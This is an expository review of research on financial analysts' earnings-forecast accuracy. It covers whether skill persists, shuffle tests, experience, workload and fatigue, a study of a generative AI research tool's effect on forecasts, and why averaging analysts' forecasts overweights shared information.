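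The average score of analysts in the top tenth also fell, from 0.95 in the year they qualified to 0.52 in the next. An average analyst would score 0.50.

Forecast age does not explain the remaining persistence. Chan and colleagues regressed the next year's score on the past score, company by company, and adding forecast age only lowered the coefficient from 0.0388 to 0.0383. But past scores alone explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in the next year's scores.

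Poor accuracy also persisted, contrary to what Sinha and colleagues had found. Among analysts who stayed in the sample, 30 percent of the least accurate quarter of analysts were in the bottom quarter again the next year, compared with 21 percent of the most accurate quarter. Of the most accurate quarter, 27.5 percent stayed at the top, while 21 percent of the least accurate quarter moved there. The least accurate quarter were also more likely to leave. They made up about 36 percent of those who left, so tests on the remaining analysts probably understate how much ability varies across the profession.

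Averaging scores over three years improved predictions of an analyst's next score less than constant skill would imply. The correlation between one year's score and the next was 0.08. If skill were constant and luck were independent each year, the three-year average should have a correlation of about 0.13 with the next year's score, but Chan and colleagues found 0.09. Part of an analyst's advantage therefore seems to fade within a few years, which would also explain why Sinha and colleagues found the strongest persistence with a single year of data.

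The later published version, *Are Analysts All Alike?* (2008), also concludes that accuracy persists to some degree but that the differences in dollar errors are not material.

Michaely, Rubin and colleagues (2017), in *Lured by the Consensus*, found a similar degree of persistence in newer data. They used annual forecasts from 1992 to 2015, with about 486,000 observations, each covering one analyst and one company in two consecutive years. They split the analysts covering each company at the median error. Analysts in the more accurate half one year were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in it the next year. Their errors the next year were also smaller, by about 8 percent of the average error.

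Accuracy also carried over between companies. Michaely and colleagues found that analysts who had been in the more accurate half on most of their other companies were about 5 percentage points more likely to be in that half on a given company the next year, even after accounting for the previous year's result on that company. This is evidence that accuracy depends partly on something general about the analyst, not only on knowledge of one company.

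That general trait may partly be a habit of revising forecasts late. Michaely and colleagues scored each analyst's last forecast before the announcement and do not list forecast age among their controls. An analyst who updates all forecasts shortly before announcements would look more accurate on every company and in every year. The 8 percent advantage is therefore probably an upper limit on the gain from better judgement alone.

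### Testing analysts against a statistical model

In *How Informative are the Unpredictable Components of Earnings Forecasts?*, de Bruijn and Franses (2015) examined what each analyst added to a forecast that anyone could have made from public information, rather than comparing analysts with one another. They used about 270,000 forecasts of annual earnings for 316 S&P 500 companies from 1995 to 2011, drawn from an initial set of about 300,000.

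A separate model for each company predicted an analyst's next forecast from information available the day before. The most useful predictor by far was the average of all analysts' latest forecasts. The analyst's previous distance from that average also helped, since analysts who had been more optimistic than their peers tended to remain so. The part of a new forecast that the model could not predict was the analyst's own contribution.

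They then compared the analyst's squared error, A², with the squared error of the model's forecast, M²:

score = (A² − M²) ÷ (A² + M²)

The score runs from −1 to +1, and a negative score means the analyst was more accurate than the model. If the analyst is off by 2 cents and the model by 4, the squared errors are 4 and 16, and the score is (4 − 16) ÷ (4 + 16), or −0.6. Because the score is bounded, a few huge errors cannot dominate an analyst's record.

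To test persistence, de Bruijn and Franses used forecasts up to 2005 to predict analysts' performance from 2006 onward. Only 1,835 of the roughly 18,000 forecasters had at least ten usable forecasts in both periods, so the test covers about 89,000 of the 300,000 forecasts. Analysts who had beaten the model by more in the first period also tended to do so in the second, with a regression coefficient of 0.41 and a standard error of 0.035. The half they predicted would do better had a median squared error 40 percent lower than the other half's, equivalent to errors about 23 percent smaller.

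This is far larger than the 4 to 8 percent found in comparisons between peers, but much of the difference may come from the choice of benchmark. The model uses information only up to the day before each forecast. An analyst who usually publishes just after a company reports its quarterly results has news that the model lacks, and would beat it year after year without being any more accurate than other analysts publishing that day. Analysts who regularly forecast early in the year also have an advantage, because analysts' median squared error was about a third of the model's then, but about nine-tenths by the fourth quarter.

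The 40 percent figure also comes from comparing analysts who follow different companies. Analysts who cover companies with stable earnings will have small errors in both periods, whatever their skill. De Bruijn and Franses found persistence in how well analysts do against their model, which is weaker evidence that some analysts are consistently better than their peers.

The journal version of de Bruijn and Franses's study, *How Informative Are Earnings Forecasts?* (2018), is inconsistent about whether the analysts' added value persists. The abstract describes it as "not persistent over time", but the results and conclusions report that it is persistent. The abstract may refer to another result. De Bruijn and Franses also estimated the best weights for combining the model's forecast with the analysts' own contributions, and weights from before 2006 worked badly afterward. This shows that the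 best weights changed, which can happen even if the same analysts remain better than others.

### Shuffling errors among analysts

An appendix to *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) contains the most recent challenge to the idea of lasting skill. It uses the second method, comparing the spread of analysts' records with what luck would produce. The analysis covers about 460,000 observations of annual EPS forecasts by 2,810 analysts between 2012 and 2019, for US companies with at least ten analysts.

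In one test, researchers divided each forecast's absolute error by the company's earnings, then averaged the results for each analyst. Next they shuffled the errors at random among analysts who had forecast the same company for the same year and at the same horizon. Each analyst kept the same companies and dates but received other analysts' errors, which removed any lasting personal advantage. The researchers repeated the shuffle many times and compared the resulting averages with the real ones.

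Knicker and colleagues found that the two distributions were nearly the same at all three horizons they show: the month of the announcement, and five and eleven months before. The most accurate analysts did slightly worse than the best in the shuffled data, whereas skill would have made them do better. Using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, they found no significant difference apart from a weak signal at one extreme. They concluded that analysts' performance is largely consistent with chance.

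This is good evidence against large differences in skill, but the test could easily miss small ones. One reason is that companies near break-even dominate an average of percentage errors and hide differences in accuracy on the other companies. Suppose an analyst is off by 5 percent on nine companies, and by 5 cents on a tenth that earned only 1 cent a share. The tenth error is 500 percent, so the analyst's average is 54.5 percent. An analyst with half the error on the first nine companies and the same error on the tenth would still average about 52 percent. Everyone who covers the tenth company is likely to have a very large error on it, so shuffling those errors changes little.

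More generally, analysts' average errors differ mainly because they cover different companies and have different luck, and the shuffle preserves both. Suppose these make analysts' averages vary with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the typical error, and true skill adds an independent variation of 10 percent. The combined standard deviation is √(30² + 10²), or 31.6 percent, barely more than the 30 percent in the shuffled data. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is about 1.3 percentage points. With 2,810 analysts, a gap must be at least 2.6 points to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the test would usually miss skill differences of this size.

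The comparison also does not follow individual analysts from one period to the next. In the earlier example, five analysts had errors of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 14 cents on one company. Shuffling those errors among the analysts leaves the distribution unchanged, even if the analyst with the 1-cent error is the most accurate every year. Averaging over many companies and years reveals lasting skill, because good results accumulate for the same people, but only as a slightly wider spread. A direct test would use the same data to check whether analysts who were relatively accurate in, say, 2012 to 2015 were also relatively accurate in 2016 to 2019.

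### How large the differences are

The evidence for persistence is compatible with the near-random distribution of records because the persistence is weak. Chan and colleagues' analyst-level comparison covered about 1,800 analysts a year, enough for a correlation of only about 0.05 to be statistically significant. Their correlation averaged 0.08, which is unlikely to be zero but is too weak to make last year's ranking a good guide to this year's.

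An analyst's past accuracy is a weak guide to future accuracy. If we pick two analysts at random and predict that the one with the better overall score last year will have the better score this year, a correlation of 0.08 means we will be right roughly 53 times in 100. If we use only their records on a single company, where the correlation is 0.04, we will be right roughly 51 times in 100.

The gain in accuracy is also modest. If the average error on a company is 10 cents, an advantage of 4 to 8 percent amounts to 0.4 to 0.8 cents, and some of that may come from more recent forecasts or from attributes such as experience. Michaely and colleagues published their study in 2024 as *Do Differences in Analyst Quality Matter for Investors Relying on Consensus Information?* They conclude that for companies with many analysts, the better analysts' average forecast is more accurate than the consensus,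 but the benefit is "not economically significant".

True differences in skill may be larger than these figures suggest, because chance puts many analysts in the wrong group. If skill is constant from year to year and luck is independent, a correlation of 0.08 means that skill accounts for 8 percent of the variance in analysts' yearly scores. The standard deviation of skill is then about 28 percent of the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of 0.08). Some analysts could therefore be noticeably better than others, but a single year's results would do little to identify them. An analyst who scored one standard deviation above average last year would be expected to score only 0.08 standard deviations above average this year.

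## What predicts a forecast's accuracy, and how an analyst's accuracy changes

An analyst's record is only weak evidence of skill, so researchers have looked for other predictors of accuracy, such as the forecast's age, the analyst's experience and the employer's size. Forecast age is the most reliable. Experience and breadth of coverage are also related to accuracy, but much of this may be due to which analysts stay in the profession and how they come to cover particular companies. An analyst's accuracy also changes with workload, sometimes within a single day.

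### Clement's regression and newer estimates

Michael Clement's *Analyst Forecast Accuracy* (1999) set the pattern for this research. Using I/B/E/S data from 1983 to 1994, Clement tested whether ability, resources and workload explain why some analysts forecast the same company better than others. The regression has this form:

relative error = b₁ × forecast age + b₂ × years as an analyst + b₃ × years covering the company + b₄ × large employer + b₅ × companies covered + b₆ × industries covered + unexplained part

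Relative error is the relative accuracy measure from the earlier example of five analysts. Clement also measured each attribute against the average for analysts covering the same company that year, so the coefficients compare analysts who cover the same company. Clement left out analysts who were already in the database in 1983, its first year, because their earlier experience was unknown. *Analyst Effort Allocation and Firms' Information Environment* (Harford, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) also uses relative error, and counts a brokerage as large if it is in the top tenth by number of analysts.

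A positive coefficient means larger errors. Clement found that relative errors grew with forecast age (b₁ was positive). *The financial analyst forecasting literature* (Ramnath, Rock and Shane, 2008) summarizes the other results. Errors were smaller for experienced analysts and those at large employers (b₂, b₃ and b₄ were negative), and larger for analysts who covered more companies or industries (b₅ and b₆ were positive).

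*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) reports newer estimates. It is mainly a study of an AI research tool, but its regression includes similar attributes. The revised version covers reports from 2022 to 2024 by 413 analyst teams at 21 brokerages. To score a team's forecast, the study takes the median error of all analysts' forecasts for the company over the previous 90 days, subtracts the team's own error, and divides by the standard deviation of the analysts' errors, so a higher score is better. If that standard deviation is 5 cents, a score of 0.2 means the team's error was 1 cent smaller than the median error.

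Among teams covering the same company, the table shows how accuracy changes from the team with the lowest value of an attribute to the team with the highest. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published t-statistics.

| Attribute | Clement: effect on accuracy | Xue and colleagues: change in score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years as an analyst | Better | −0.32 | −0.99 to 0.35 |
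| Years covering the company | Better | +0.03 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Size of employer | Better | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.15 |
| Companies covered | Worse | +0.23 | 0.00 to 0.46 |
| Size of analyst's team | – | +0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| Forecasts issued the year before | – | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 |

Only the number of companies covered comes close to statistical significance, and its sign is the opposite of Clement's. But Clement compared different analysts with one another, whereas Xue and colleagues removed each analyst's average accuracy and each brokerage's average for the year, which takes out most of the lasting differences that Clement measured. An analyst's experience relative to rivals also changes little in three years, which is why the range in the first row is wide. The newer figures suggest that a given analyst gains little accuracy from a few more years covering a company, but they don't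 rule out that veterans are more accurate than novices.

### Forecast age and revision frequency

A newer forecast can use information that did not exist when older ones came out. In the same data, a newly revised forecast scored 0.435 on average, which means it was about 2.2 cents closer to the actual result than the median forecast of the previous 90 days if the standard deviation was 5 cents. Forecasts issued within three days after an earnings announcement scored another 0.16 higher, or 0.8 cents. Some of the 2.2 cents may reflect who wrote the reports, since five large brokerages produced nearly 80 percent of them. Still, no analyst attribute in the table has as clear an effect.

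Mozes (2003), an older study cited by Ramnath and colleagues, found that analysts who responded quickly to news were less accurate than those who forecast later, although the quick analysts' forecasts improved more on the ones already outstanding. This seems to conflict with the result from Xue and colleagues, but the two are compatible because Xue and colleagues compare each forecast with earlier ones, whereas comparing everyone's final forecasts favors analysts who wait.

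*Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts* (Jacob, Lys and Neale, 1999), which studied forecasts from 1981 to 1992, found that analysts who revise often also tend to be more accurate. Frequent revision may be a sign of effort, but it also keeps forecasts recent. An analyst who revises every 30 days has a forecast that is 15 days old on average, compared with 45 days for one who revises every 90. At the earlier example's rate of 1 cent of error for every ten days, that difference in age adds 3 cents. A regression has to include forecast age before its results can be read as evidence that frequent revisers have better judgement.

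### Experience: learning or selection

Experienced analysts may be more accurate because they have learned, or because weaker analysts have left. Suppose half of a group of new analysts have typical errors of 9 cents, the other half 11 cents, and nobody improves. If 10 percent of the better half and 30 percent of the weaker half leave each year, 59 percent of the better analysts and 17 percent of the weaker ones remain after five years. The average error among those who remain is 9.4 cents, down from 10, so experience predicts accuracy even though no one improved. Actual departures follow this pattern to some extent, since the least accurate analysts in Chan and colleagues' data were more likely to leave.

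Mikhail, Walther and Willis (1997), in *Do Security Analysts Improve Their Performance with Experience?*, used quarterly forecasts to test whether analysts learn from experience. They measured experience as the number of earlier quarters in which the analyst had forecast the same company's earnings. Analysts with more experience were more accurate, which is consistent with learning by repetition. The data came from Zacks, a competitor of I/B/E/S, and covered 1980–1995, according to Ramnath and colleagues.

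Jacob and colleagues also used Zacks data but found no effect of experience once they allowed for each analyst's aptitude for forecasting each company. Their result held in a smaller sample where they could measure experience accurately. Analysts may simply stay longer with companies they forecast well from the start, in which case their long experience with a company would not be the cause of their accuracy.

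*Individual differences and analyst forecast accuracy* (Luo and Xie, 2012) allowed for lasting differences between analysts instead of between pairs of analysts and companies. General experience then lost explanatory power, but years covering the company still predicted accuracy. This differs from the result of Jacob and colleagues, as would be expected if analysts tend to keep the companies they forecast best. For example, an analyst who is average overall but understands airlines unusually well might keep the airlines and give up the retailers over the years. Adjusting for the analyst's aptitude for each company removes the advantage on airlines from the data, but adjusting only for the analyst's average accuracy leaves it there, where it looks like a benefit of experience.

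Luo and Xie also found that analysts benefit from general experience only in the early and middle parts of their careers. A regression that fits one straight line to all careers would not show this.

*The Effect of Experience on Security Analyst Underreaction* (Mikhail, Walther and Willis, 2003) provides some more direct evidence of learning. Analysts who had followed a company longer were less prone to revise their forecasts too little after it reported earnings. This is a plausible way for experience to improve accuracy, although analysts who underreact less might also be more likely to remain in the job. Other mistakes may get worse with experience. Michel and Pandes (2013) found that experienced analysts were more overconfident, particularly about companies with highly uncertain prospects.

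The evidence suggests that analysts get at most modestly better at forecasting a particular company's results as they gain experience covering it. Once we know how accurate an analyst usually is, a long career is a poor reason to trust their forecast.

### Employer size and job moves

Large brokerages can give analysts more data and support staff, which may improve their forecasts. Clement found that analysts at large brokerages were more accurate, as did Jacob and colleagues. But large brokerages may also attract better analysts, as Harford and colleagues point out. *On the Structure of Analyst Research Portfolios and Forecast Accuracy* (Kini, Mian and colleagues, 2006) cites Hong and Kubik's (2003) finding that accurate US analysts tend to have better careers. Accuracy may therefore lead to a job at a large brokerage as well as result from working at one.

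Job moves can help separate the two explanations because the analyst stays the same while the resources change. An analyst who joins a larger brokerage should become more accurate relative to others covering the same companies if resources matter, but not if large brokerages merely hire better analysts.

Simply comparing an analyst's accuracy before and after a move would still mislead, because brokerages are likely to hire analysts after unusually good years. Accuracy usually falls after such years whether or not the analyst moves, which could hide a real benefit from the new employer. A fair test would compare analysts who moved with analysts who had equally good records and stayed. It should also use only companies the analyst covered both before and after, since a new job may bring a different list of companies.

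### Companies with complex accounts

Some companies are harder for all analysts to forecast. Hoitash, Hoitash and Yezegel (2017), in *The Effect of Accounting Reporting Complexity on Financial Analysts*, measured the complexity of companies' accounts using the electronic tags attached to items in their financial reports. Companies with more complex accounts had fewer analysts, less accurate forecasts and more disagreement among them. Derivatives, pensions and assets carried at estimated market value were each associated with lower accuracy. All three can change reported profit for reasons unrelated to sales.

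Measuring relative accuracy removes most of this effect, so complexity matters more for judging how far to trust the consensus than for ranking analysts, though it can still affect their ranking. Hoitash and colleagues found that complexity reduced accuracy less for analysts with longer careers, more experience of the company or fewer industries to cover. Expertise may therefore improve accuracy more for an insurer with large derivative positions than for a restaurant chain, and an average effect of experience across companies would not show this difference.

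### Covering more companies and industries

An analyst who covers more companies has less time for each. In an experiment with 56 analysts at investment firms, cited by Ramnath and colleagues, those who followed fewer companies than the median made better decisions. But broader coverage can also help. Kini and colleagues give the example of an analyst of shipbuilders who also covers shipping companies and so has a better idea of how many ships they will order.

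Analysts and brokerages choose how many industries each analyst covers, so the effect of covering more is hard to measure. Suppose large brokerages assign strong analysts to one industry each, and their errors average 9 cents. Small brokerages need each analyst to cover two industries, and their weaker analysts' errors average 10 cents. If those weaker analysts would have averaged 10.5 cents with only one industry, covering two reduced their average error by half a cent. A direct comparison would still show the analysts who cover two industries doing 1 cent worse.

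Kini and colleagues tried to correct for this choice with analysts from 53 countries outside the United States, using data from 1996 to 2002. An ordinary regression showed no effect of covering several countries or several sectors. They then used a two-step method developed by the economist James Heckman:

1. Estimate how likely an analyst is to cover more than one country or sector, using factors such as the size of the market, how closely its shares move together, and whether the employer is a US brokerage.
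2. Add a correction based on that estimate to the regression for accuracy, to account for unmeasured traits that affect both coverage and accuracy.

After the correction, analysts with broader coverage made more accurate forecasts. Kini and colleagues also found that analysts spread their coverage more when companies within a country or sector had less in common, and specializing would therefore have saved them less work.

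The correction works best when something influences the choice of coverage without directly affecting accuracy, but a brokerage's nationality may affect both. The corrected result has the opposite sign to Clement's, but it comes from a different sample of international analysts, among whom the effect was already zero before the correction. Covering two sectors is also different from covering twice as many companies. Luo and Xie found that coverage complexity, like general experience, lost explanatory power once they allowed for individual differences. Clement's result is therefore weak evidence that taking companies away from an analyst would improve the remaining forecasts.

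### Limited attention, busy days and fatigue

Comparing the companies that one analyst covers gives better evidence. Harford and colleagues ranked each analyst's companies by market value, trading volume and ownership by large investors. From 1983 to 2012, analysts forecast more accurately, and revised more often, for the companies that ranked higher among those they covered. These companies matter most to an analyst's career because they generate more trading commissions and attract clients who vote in analyst rankings.

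The result held when Harford and colleagues looked only at how the same analyst's forecasts for the same company changed over time. Suppose an analyst covers a mid-sized bank and several small ones, then takes on three giant banks. The mid-sized bank may be no harder to forecast than before, but it is now less important to the analyst, and the forecasts for it tend to become less accurate. The pattern was stronger for analysts who covered more companies, as we would expect if analysts have limited attention.

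Analysts' workloads have grown. In *Why and How Do Analysts Make Multiple Forecasts in a Day?*, Lin and Zhang (2024) found that the average analyst issued 27 one-year-ahead forecasts of annual EPS in 2002 and 49 in 2022, as coverage rose from 8 to 11 companies and the number of forecasts per company from 3.4 to 4.4. The share of forecasts issued on a day when the analyst published at least one other rose from 40 to 60 percent.

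Accuracy also seems to decline over a busy day. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) found that forecasts were less accurate the more an analyst had already issued that day. Xue and colleagues report that, in the published version of the paper, accuracy fell by 0.225 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in the forecast's rank in the day's sequence. Later forecasts were also more likely to be round numbers, to repeat the analyst's previous forecast or to stay close to the consensus, which Hirshleifer and colleagues interpret as mental shortcuts.

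Analysts' last forecasts of the day may be worse for reasons other than fatigue. Psychologists dispute whether decision fatigue exists, as Hirshleifer acknowledges in NBER's *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors*. Analysts tend to deal with their important companies first, according to research that Lin and Zhang cite. Their last forecasts would then be worse even if they were alert, because those forecasts concern companies that get less effort. This explanation fits the repeated and rounded forecasts as well as fatigue does.

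The timing of forecasts also makes their order hard to interpret. Lin and Zhang found that about a third of forecasts issued on multi-forecast days appeared in the same second as another for the same industry, probably as part of one industry report. The order of publication within such a batch doesn't show when the analyst did the work. Many other busy days occur because several companies announce earnings at once, which leaves less time for each whether or not the analyst is tired.

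Issuing several forecasts in a day is partly a work habit. Differences between analysts explained about half of the variation in whether they did this, while changes over time explained about 1 percent. Lin and Zhang conclude that the practice has become more common since 2002 mainly because of new analysts who work this way. A study of fatigue therefore needs to compare an analyst's busy days with the same analyst's quiet ones, preferably for equally important companies.

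### Generative AI and the limits of attention

AI tools can save analysts time, but they can also give them more to read. On December 14, 2023, the financial data company FactSet announced Mercury, an AI tool that answers plain-language questions using FactSet's databases and produces charts. Xue and colleagues could not observe who used it. They instead counted a report as exposed to the tool if it cited FactSet as a data source after the launch, and compared changes in the two kinds of report:

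effect = (FactSet reports after − FactSet reports before) − (other reports after − other reports before)

Their regression made this comparison among reports by the same analyst and adjusted for the date, the company in that year and the brokerage in that year. After the launch, the average number of information sources in FactSet reports rose from 19 to 24, while the average for other reports changed little. The share of FactSet reports issued within three days after an earnings announcement rose by 3.3 percentage points relative to other reports.

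Relative accuracy fell by 0.157 standard deviations. If analysts' errors have a standard deviation of 5 cents, the drop is about 0.8 cents, or just over a third of the advantage a new forecast usually has over those from the previous 90 days. The first version of the study, from November 2025, reported a much larger effect, with errors rising by $0.44 a share, or 59 percent. The revised figure is the better guide because it compares analysts with others forecasting the same company.

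It is less certain that AI caused the decline. Many of the analysts who cited FactSet may not have used its AI products, because only a little over 50 clients had joined the preview program for them by the end of FactSet's 2024 fiscal year. Xue and colleagues argue that such misclassification makes the effect look smaller than it is, which is right if the mistakes are unrelated to accuracy. But they may be related. The share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled, from 25 percent before the launch to 50 percent by late 2024, and analysts may have turned to it for forecasts they were finding difficult. Reports that cited other data vendors showed no similar change, which counts against an industry-wide explanation but does not rule out the possibility that analysts used FactSet for harder forecasts.

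Xue and colleagues propose that the tool gave analysts more conflicting evidence than they had time to reconcile. They used a language model to label each piece of evidence in a report as pointing to higher earnings, lower earnings or neither. Evidence in FactSet reports became more mixed after the launch, and reports with more mixed evidence were less accurate. The loss of accuracy was also larger for analysts with less attention to spare:

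| Comparison | Change in accuracy: attention scarce | Change in accuracy: attention less scarce | One-sided p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many or few companies covered | −0.174 | +0.044 | 0.029 |
| Small or large team | −0.191 | −0.020 | 0.069 |
| Several companies or one company revised that day | −0.205 | −0.066 | 0.092 |

All three comparisons point in the expected direction, but none would be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test. Measured conflict also accounts for very little of the decline. The conflict score rose by 0.016, and each one-unit rise was associated with a 0.256 fall in accuracy, so the increase would account for about 0.004 of the total drop of 0.157, or less than 3 percent. The score is crude and may miss much of the real conflict, but the evidence here supports limited attention as an explanation more than it supports conflicting signals.

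Xue and colleagues tested whether the information itself got worse by training a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict EPS from the evidence in each report, the company's accounts and the recent consensus. They trained it on 70 percent of the data, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times with different splits. The model's typical error was about 14 percent smaller than the analysts'. In these tests, the analysts' accuracy fell by 0.100 after the launch, while the model's did not change significantly.

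They conclude that the evidence remained useful and that analysts had trouble combining it. However, the model also had the consensus, so it could have predicted well while largely ignoring the reports. The random splits also let it learn from later years, which no analyst could do. A separate test is more convincing. Positive and negative evidence in the reports predicted changes in earnings about as well after the launch as before, so invented or irrelevant material from the AI is an unlikely cause.

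Other studies associate AI with better forecasts. According to Xue and colleagues, Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) found that Italian analysts processed information less well when they lost access to ChatGPT during Italy's month-long ban. Shanthikumar and Yoo (2024) found that investment banks that hired more AI specialists between 2010 and 2019, before the current generation of tools, issued more accurate forecasts. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mostly saved analysts time on routine work, whereas Mercury gave them more material to assess.

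In 2026, Bradshaw, Ma and colleagues found that investors reacted less to AI-generated reports by nonprofessional analysts on the website Seeking Alpha. Similarly, in the FactSet study, abnormal trading around exposed reports fell by 21 percent of its average level. These weaker reactions could mean that investors noticed the lower accuracy, or that the reports repeated what investors already knew.

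## Shared information, herding and exaggeration

Analysts who cover the same company read the same accounts and listen to the same earnings calls. An error in this shared information enters every forecast, so averaging cannot remove it. A simple average is therefore not the best combination of forecasts, even when the analysts are honest and equally skilled. Analysts may shift their published forecasts toward the consensus or away from it. Such a shift can make the average more accurate even if it makes each forecast less accurate.

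### Why the average gives shared information too much weight

Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, treat each forecast as a blend of two signals. The public signal, P, is what every analyst knows, such as an estimate drawn from the company's accounts. The private signal, Xᵢ, is what analyst i alone has learned, perhaps by calling suppliers. Each signal equals actual earnings plus an error that averages zero. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision h and each private signal has precision s, the best forecast analyst i can make is:

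Fᵢ = (h × P + s × Xᵢ) ÷ (h + s)

The average of N such forecasts has the same form, with the average private signal, X̄, in place of Xᵢ:

average forecast = (h × P + s × X̄) ÷ (h + s)

Someone who could see all the signals would have one public signal and N private ones, and would combine them differently:

efficient forecast = (h × P + N × s × X̄) ÷ (h + N × s)

The average gives the public signal a weight of h/(h + s) regardless of the number of analysts, but the right weight is h/(h + Ns). Although each analyst was right to rely on the public signal, the average counts it once for every analyst. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) proved this in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*.

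The mean squared errors are:

average forecast: h/(h + s)² + s/(N(h + s)²)

efficient forecast: 1/(h + Ns)

In the first expression, the public-signal term stays the same as N grows, and only the private-signal term shrinks. Suppose h and s are both 1 and there are ten analysts. The average gives the public signal a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/11, and its squared error is 0.275 instead of 0.091. One analyst alone has a squared error of 0.5, and averaging an unlimited number of analysts would reduce it only to 0.25.

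If the public signal in this example is $1.00 and the average forecast is $1.04, the private signals must average $1.08. The efficient forecast is then about $1.073. We can also write it as a correction to the average:

efficient forecast = average + [(N − 1)h ÷ (h + Ns)] × (average − P)

Here the term in square brackets is 9/11, or 0.82, so the correction adds 3.3 cents to the average. If analysts had only the public signal when they made their previous forecasts, P is the average of those forecasts. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend adding a positive multiple of the latest change in the average forecast to the current average.

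The derivation assumes that analysts report their best estimates, know how precise their signals are, and have equally precise private signals with independent errors. It also assumes that they have no information about earnings beyond the public and private signals, so shared knowledge, such as last year's earnings, has to count as part of the public signal.

Private information can also be separate facts rather than noisy estimates of the same total. Suppose everyone expects $1.00, and each of ten analysts knows about a different product that will add 1 cent. Each forecasts $1.01, so the average is also $1.01, but the facts together imply $1.10. In a model of this kind, *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that averaging gives shared information the right weight but private information too little.

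The example with h = s = 1 also overstates the possible gain, because it leaves out events that nobody can foresee. If these add 0.5 to the squared error of every forecast, the efficient forecast reduces squared error by 24 percent, from 0.775 to 0.591, instead of by 67 percent. In practice the gain may be even smaller. Crowe (2010), in *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, found that a simple adjustment for shared information reduced errors in consensus forecasts of countries' economic growth by 5 percent.

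Another way to find the shared part is to ask forecasters to predict their peers' average forecast as well as the outcome, as *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) combines the answers by taking three times the average forecast minus twice the average prediction of peers' forecasts. In the example above, analysts would on average expect their peers to forecast $1.02, so the combined forecast is 3 × $1.04 − 2 × $1.02 = $1.08. This equals the average private signal and is close to the efficient forecast. But databases such as I/B/E/S do not collect analysts' predictions of one another's forecasts.

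### Estimating how much information analysts share

Nobody can observe h and s directly, but Barron and colleagues show how to infer them from published forecasts. In their model, analysts disagree only because their private signals differ, while the error of a large average comes mainly from the public signal. Let D be the expected variance of the forecasts, which is dispersion squared, and SE the mean squared error of the consensus. The calculation has three steps:

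1. Subtract the private error that remains in the average to get the variance of the common error: C = SE − D/N.
2. Add the disagreement back to get one analyst's mean squared error: V = C + D.
3. Calculate the precisions: h = C/V² and s = D/V².

If there are ten analysts, D = 0.25 and SE = 0.275, then C = 0.25 and V = 0.5, so h and s are both 1, as in the example.

The method needs averages over many company-quarters. In the earlier example of five analysts, the forecasts had a variance of 57.5 squared cents and the consensus was off by 1 cent. C would be 1 − 57.5/5, or −10.5, but a variance can't be negative. If the plant stoppage had cut EPS to $0.74, the same forecasts would give a C of about 950, and shared information would seem to make up 94 percent of what the analysts knew.

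Byard (1998), cited by Barron and colleagues, used their method and found that private information made up 20 percent of analysts' total precision a year before annual earnings announcements and 56 percent immediately before them. This suggests that analysts learn different things as the year goes on, so combining their forecasts becomes more useful. But the method counts unforeseeable events and any optimism analysts share as errors in public information, so part of the increase could come from the fall in optimism and uncertainty as the announcement approaches.

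### What counts as herding or exaggeration

An analyst herds by publishing a forecast closer to the consensus than their own best estimate, and exaggerates by publishing one farther from it. If the consensus is $1.00, an analyst who expects $1.01 and publishes $1.03 is exaggerating, while one who expects $1.10 and publishes $1.06 is herding. The herding analyst's forecast is twice as far from the consensus as the exaggerating analyst's.

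We therefore can't tell from a forecast's distance from the consensus whether an analyst is herding or exaggerating unless we also know what the analyst believed. Honest forecasts also cluster when public information is precise or when analysts have little private information, so the low dispersion that Guedj and Bouchaud found is weak evidence of herding.

Herding and exaggeration have opposite effects on the average. The table uses the same example of ten analysts and changes only the weight each puts on private information.

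| Weight on private signal | One analyst's squared error | Average's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (herding) | 0.520 | 0.376 |
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.500 | 0.275 |
| 0.60 (exaggeration) | 0.520 | 0.196 |
| 0.91 (extreme exaggeration) | 0.835 | 0.091 |

Slight herding and slight exaggeration reduce each analyst's accuracy by the same amount. But herding raises the squared error of the average forecast by 37 percent, while exaggeration lowers it by 29 percent. Rewarding analysts only for individual accuracy would therefore not produce the most accurate consensus.

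### Evidence that analysts exaggerate good news

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, tested whether analysts give their private information the right weight. They used 1,367,599 quarterly earnings forecasts from 1985 to 2001, made by 5,306 analysts in the Zacks database. For each forecast, they calculated a consensus from forecasts issued at least a day earlier, with more weight on recent ones. They then estimated this regression:

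forecast error = company's average + b × (forecast − consensus) + unexplained part

If analysts weight their information correctly, the distance of their forecasts from the consensus should not predict their errors, and b should be zero. If the best weight on private information is w and the analyst uses k, then b = 1 − w/k. For example, suppose private information points to earnings 10 cents above the consensus and the best weight on it is 0.5. An analyst who gives it a weight of 0.6 will forecast 6 cents above the consensus and be 1 cent too high on average, so b is 1/6.

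Chen and Jiang also counted how often forecasts overshot, meaning that they were above the consensus and too high, or below it and too low. If analysts weight their information correctly, this should happen half the time.

| Forecasts | b | Implied weight ÷ best weight | Overshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 1.23 | 50.6% |
| Above the consensus | 0.75 | 4.00 | 67.4% |
| Below the consensus | −0.14 | 0.88 | 41.2% |

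On average, analysts gave private information about 23 percent too much weight, but the typical forecast was weighted almost correctly, since only 50.6 percent of forecasts overshot. Analysts exaggerated when they were more optimistic than the consensus and held back slightly when they were more pessimistic. Chen and Jiang describe a value of 0.75 as 75 percent too much weight, although their formula implies four times the right weight.

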